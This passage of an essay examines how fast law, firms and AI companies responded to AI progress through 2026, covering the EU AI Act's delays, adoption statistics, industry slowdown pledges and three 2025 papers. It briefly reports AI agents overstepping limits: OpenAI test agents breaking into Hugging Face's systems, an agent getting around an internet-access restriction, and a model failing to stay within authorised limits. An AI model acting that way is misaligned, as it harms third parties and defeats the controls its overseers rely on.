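The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the first by sixteen months and the second by a year, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

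The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by what people use them for, such as hiring staff or marking exams. A chatbot that can do both, and also write malware, doesn't fit this scheme. Negotiators had started to discuss general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, but they added most of the rules for the largest models afterwards. In Collingridge's terms, they could not have known in 2021 what they would need to control. ChatGPT was the most important product to arrive during the negotiations, and a faster law would have been finished too early to take it into account.

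The EU took five years to get from proposal to enforcement, which is quite fast in calendar time, at a ninth of Ogburn's shortest lag, but much slower relative to the technology. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. At the slower rate, it would have doubled nearly ten times in the 63 months between proposal and enforcement, a factor of about 900. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, horizons would grow sixteenfold during the sixteen-month postponement alone.

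These numbers need some caution because METR's tasks come mostly from software and similar work, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for most employers. A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A law also doesn't need rewriting every time a model improves. The Act's ban on manipulating people into harming themselves applies however capable the system is. The Act also imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations and allows the Commission to change this figure without a new law, so some of its drafters had evidently thought about the pacing problem.

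Other governments moved faster. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put a revised version into force that August. The Italian regulator was applying an existing law to one company, and the Chinese government didn't have to bargain with an elected parliament and 27 member states. Much of the EU's delay therefore came from consultation and consent, which many Europeans would not want to give up for a faster procedure.

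### How fast firms absorbed AI

More had argued that even a superintelligence would have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. Programming is a good place to test this, because AI does it well and every step leaves a record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

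One would expect these numbers if writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes a fraction c of the work on a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The total time falls from 1 to 1 − c + c/2.8. For releases to rise by 30 percent, this total must equal 1/1.3, so c is about 0.36. With everything else unchanged, even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to want it. The downloads suggest that the time people have to try new programs is another limit.

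Adoption across the whole economy is slower. Figures from the US Census Bureau, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), show the share of firms using AI rising from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would pass 50 percent in a little under five years. Adopting AI also doesn't mean that it has changed a firm much. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and his colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

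All this supports More, at least for tools that work inside existing firms. It also looks much like Finney's social shear. About 78 percent of American firms report not using AI, while the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost about $600 a day, which would come to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days.

The figures don't test the harder case, in which AI systems run companies themselves and can ignore everybody else's habits. AI laboratories are not such companies, but they are new firms that organise their work around the technology, and their revenue has grown about threefold a year. They still depend heavily on slow institutions for electricity, land and permission to build. Cunningham and his colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Hanson's 1998 list of bottlenecks included regulatory approval, land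 and energy, and all three now affect the one industry that might accelerate itself.

### The calls for a slower pace

Vinge thought competition would defeat any attempt to restrain AI research. For most of the time since 1993, his claim went largely untested because nobody with much influence made such an attempt. In 2026, some of the leading companies tried.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, 2026). The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

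On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry must control its pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions the call for pacing and describes the model as the new leader. The release gave competitors no reason to slow down, though it was not quite hypocritical, since outside evaluators had tested the model first and Amodei had not proposed to stop releasing products.

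Late in September, after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI halted other training that let its most capable models use tools. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Such measures may make companies more careful, but they don't slow AI development.

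The companies went further two months later. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building its next flagship model, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and compliance work. Amodei stressed that no incident had caused the delay. He wrote that voluntary steps were not enough and proposed principles for a federal law.

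One of his proposals would, for an initial period, make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese edition of the same article. This would set a minimum for Ord's generation time, so growth could not become infinite if everyone obeyed. But if the wait kept the doubling time in Yudkowsky's model from falling below 90 days, computing power would still eventually grow sixteenfold every year, which legislators might find as hard to keep up with as a singularity.

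OpenAI answered within hours with a proposal for flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it could control the risks of one level before moving to the next. OpenAI did not explain what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed with the others and saw no need for the industry to slow down at all.

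These events refute the crudest version of Vinge's argument, in which no competitor ever waits. Anthropic delayed its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and investors didn't seem to mind, since its shares rose 16 percent that day. But the delay was short. If time horizons double every four months, a rival that kept working would extend its models' time horizon by about 27 percent in six weeks. OpenAI made almost exactly Vinge's argument when it said the whole industry should agree on safety rules because cautious companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones.

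The leading companies may also gain from a slowdown. Each new model costs far more than the last, and the journalist Reed Albergotti pointed out that investors can more easily see how companies will make a profit if they don't have to spend billions on an endless race. Critics also suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would burden smaller competitors. If these suspicions are right, the pauses are weaker evidence of conscience than the companies would like. The economist Alex Tabarrok, however, doubts that companies can easily capture regulators on an issue the public is watching so closely.

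Vinge treated competition almost as a law of nature, but part of it comes from antitrust law. Rivals who agree to slow down together may be forming an illegal cartel, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be allowed. Here an institution that legislators designed to protect consumers keeps companies racing, and legislators could change that with a short exemption.

Vinge's strongest claim, that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it, remains untested because governments are not that afraid. Trump was sceptical of the calls for a slower pace. The September paper proposes that governments set a speed limit on capabilities and have the power to shut down dangerous experiments, and at the end of November Amodei was still asking Congress for a law. The companies have shown that they can stop for a few weeks, but whether they could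 stop for years, with competitors in other countries, depends on trust and inspection, which Vinge left out.

### Three present forms of the dispute

In 2025 three papers took positions that the Extropians would have recognised, though none of them is simply a revival of an old one.

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession about new weapons, AI-backed dictatorships, claims to resources in space and the rights of digital minds. If a century were compressed into ten years, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would become about 31 hours, and the three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima would become less than four months. Kennedy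 spent most of the first week of the missile crisis deciding in secret how to respond, and several of his advisers changed their minds during that week.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave all these questions to the greater intelligence that is coming, as Clemmensen proposed for economics, because some decisions must be made before AI is good enough to help or before anyone has reason to trust its advice. If a few companies seize control early on, the wisdom of later machines will not matter much. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to begin now on the problems that can't wait, and to make sure that AI useful for deliberation and forecasting arrives early. This gives institutions a great deal to do, but it assumes that preparations made now will survive a decade of extraordinary change.

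The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), deny that institutions will face such a sudden test. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took several decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and they argue that adoption is much slower than the other two. Even after a diagnostic system beats doctors on a test, a hospital has to check that it works on its own patients, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before using it. In their view, such steps limit how fast AI can affect society, however fast research advances.

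Their argument is close to More's, and the adoption figures of 2026 support it. It is weaker inside the laboratories, where the people who build a system also use it, with no equivalent of a hospital committee to slow them. They also recommend resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it, over trying to keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it. That works well for harms that arrive gradually or repeatedly. But slow adoption does not protect people from every kind of accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company before anyone had decided to adopt them.

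*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, questions an assumption nearly everyone made in the 1990s, that institutions would serve people's interests if they could keep up. It argues that states, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, firms need workers and customers, and ideas spread only if people choose to repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if no machine ever rebels and each step seems sensible at the time.

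Countries that depend on oil are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil relies less on its citizens' work, and many such governments have given their citizens little say. Moravec's comfortable retirement, in which taxes on automated companies support everybody, would put every country in roughly this position. Oil wealth need not end in dictatorship, as Norway shows, but Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil. Kulveit and his colleagues also describe how the three systems can weaken one another. A company that replaces its workers becomes richer and can lobby for laws that favour automation, and as people lose their incomes, they lose the means to object.

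This reverses the usual worry about cultural lag. A parliament that used AI to draft, debate and pass laws at machine speed would solve the pacing problem, but its members might no longer understand what they were voting for. Some of the delay in older institutions comes from people reading a bill, arguing about it and changing their minds, so removing all of the delay would also remove them from the decision.
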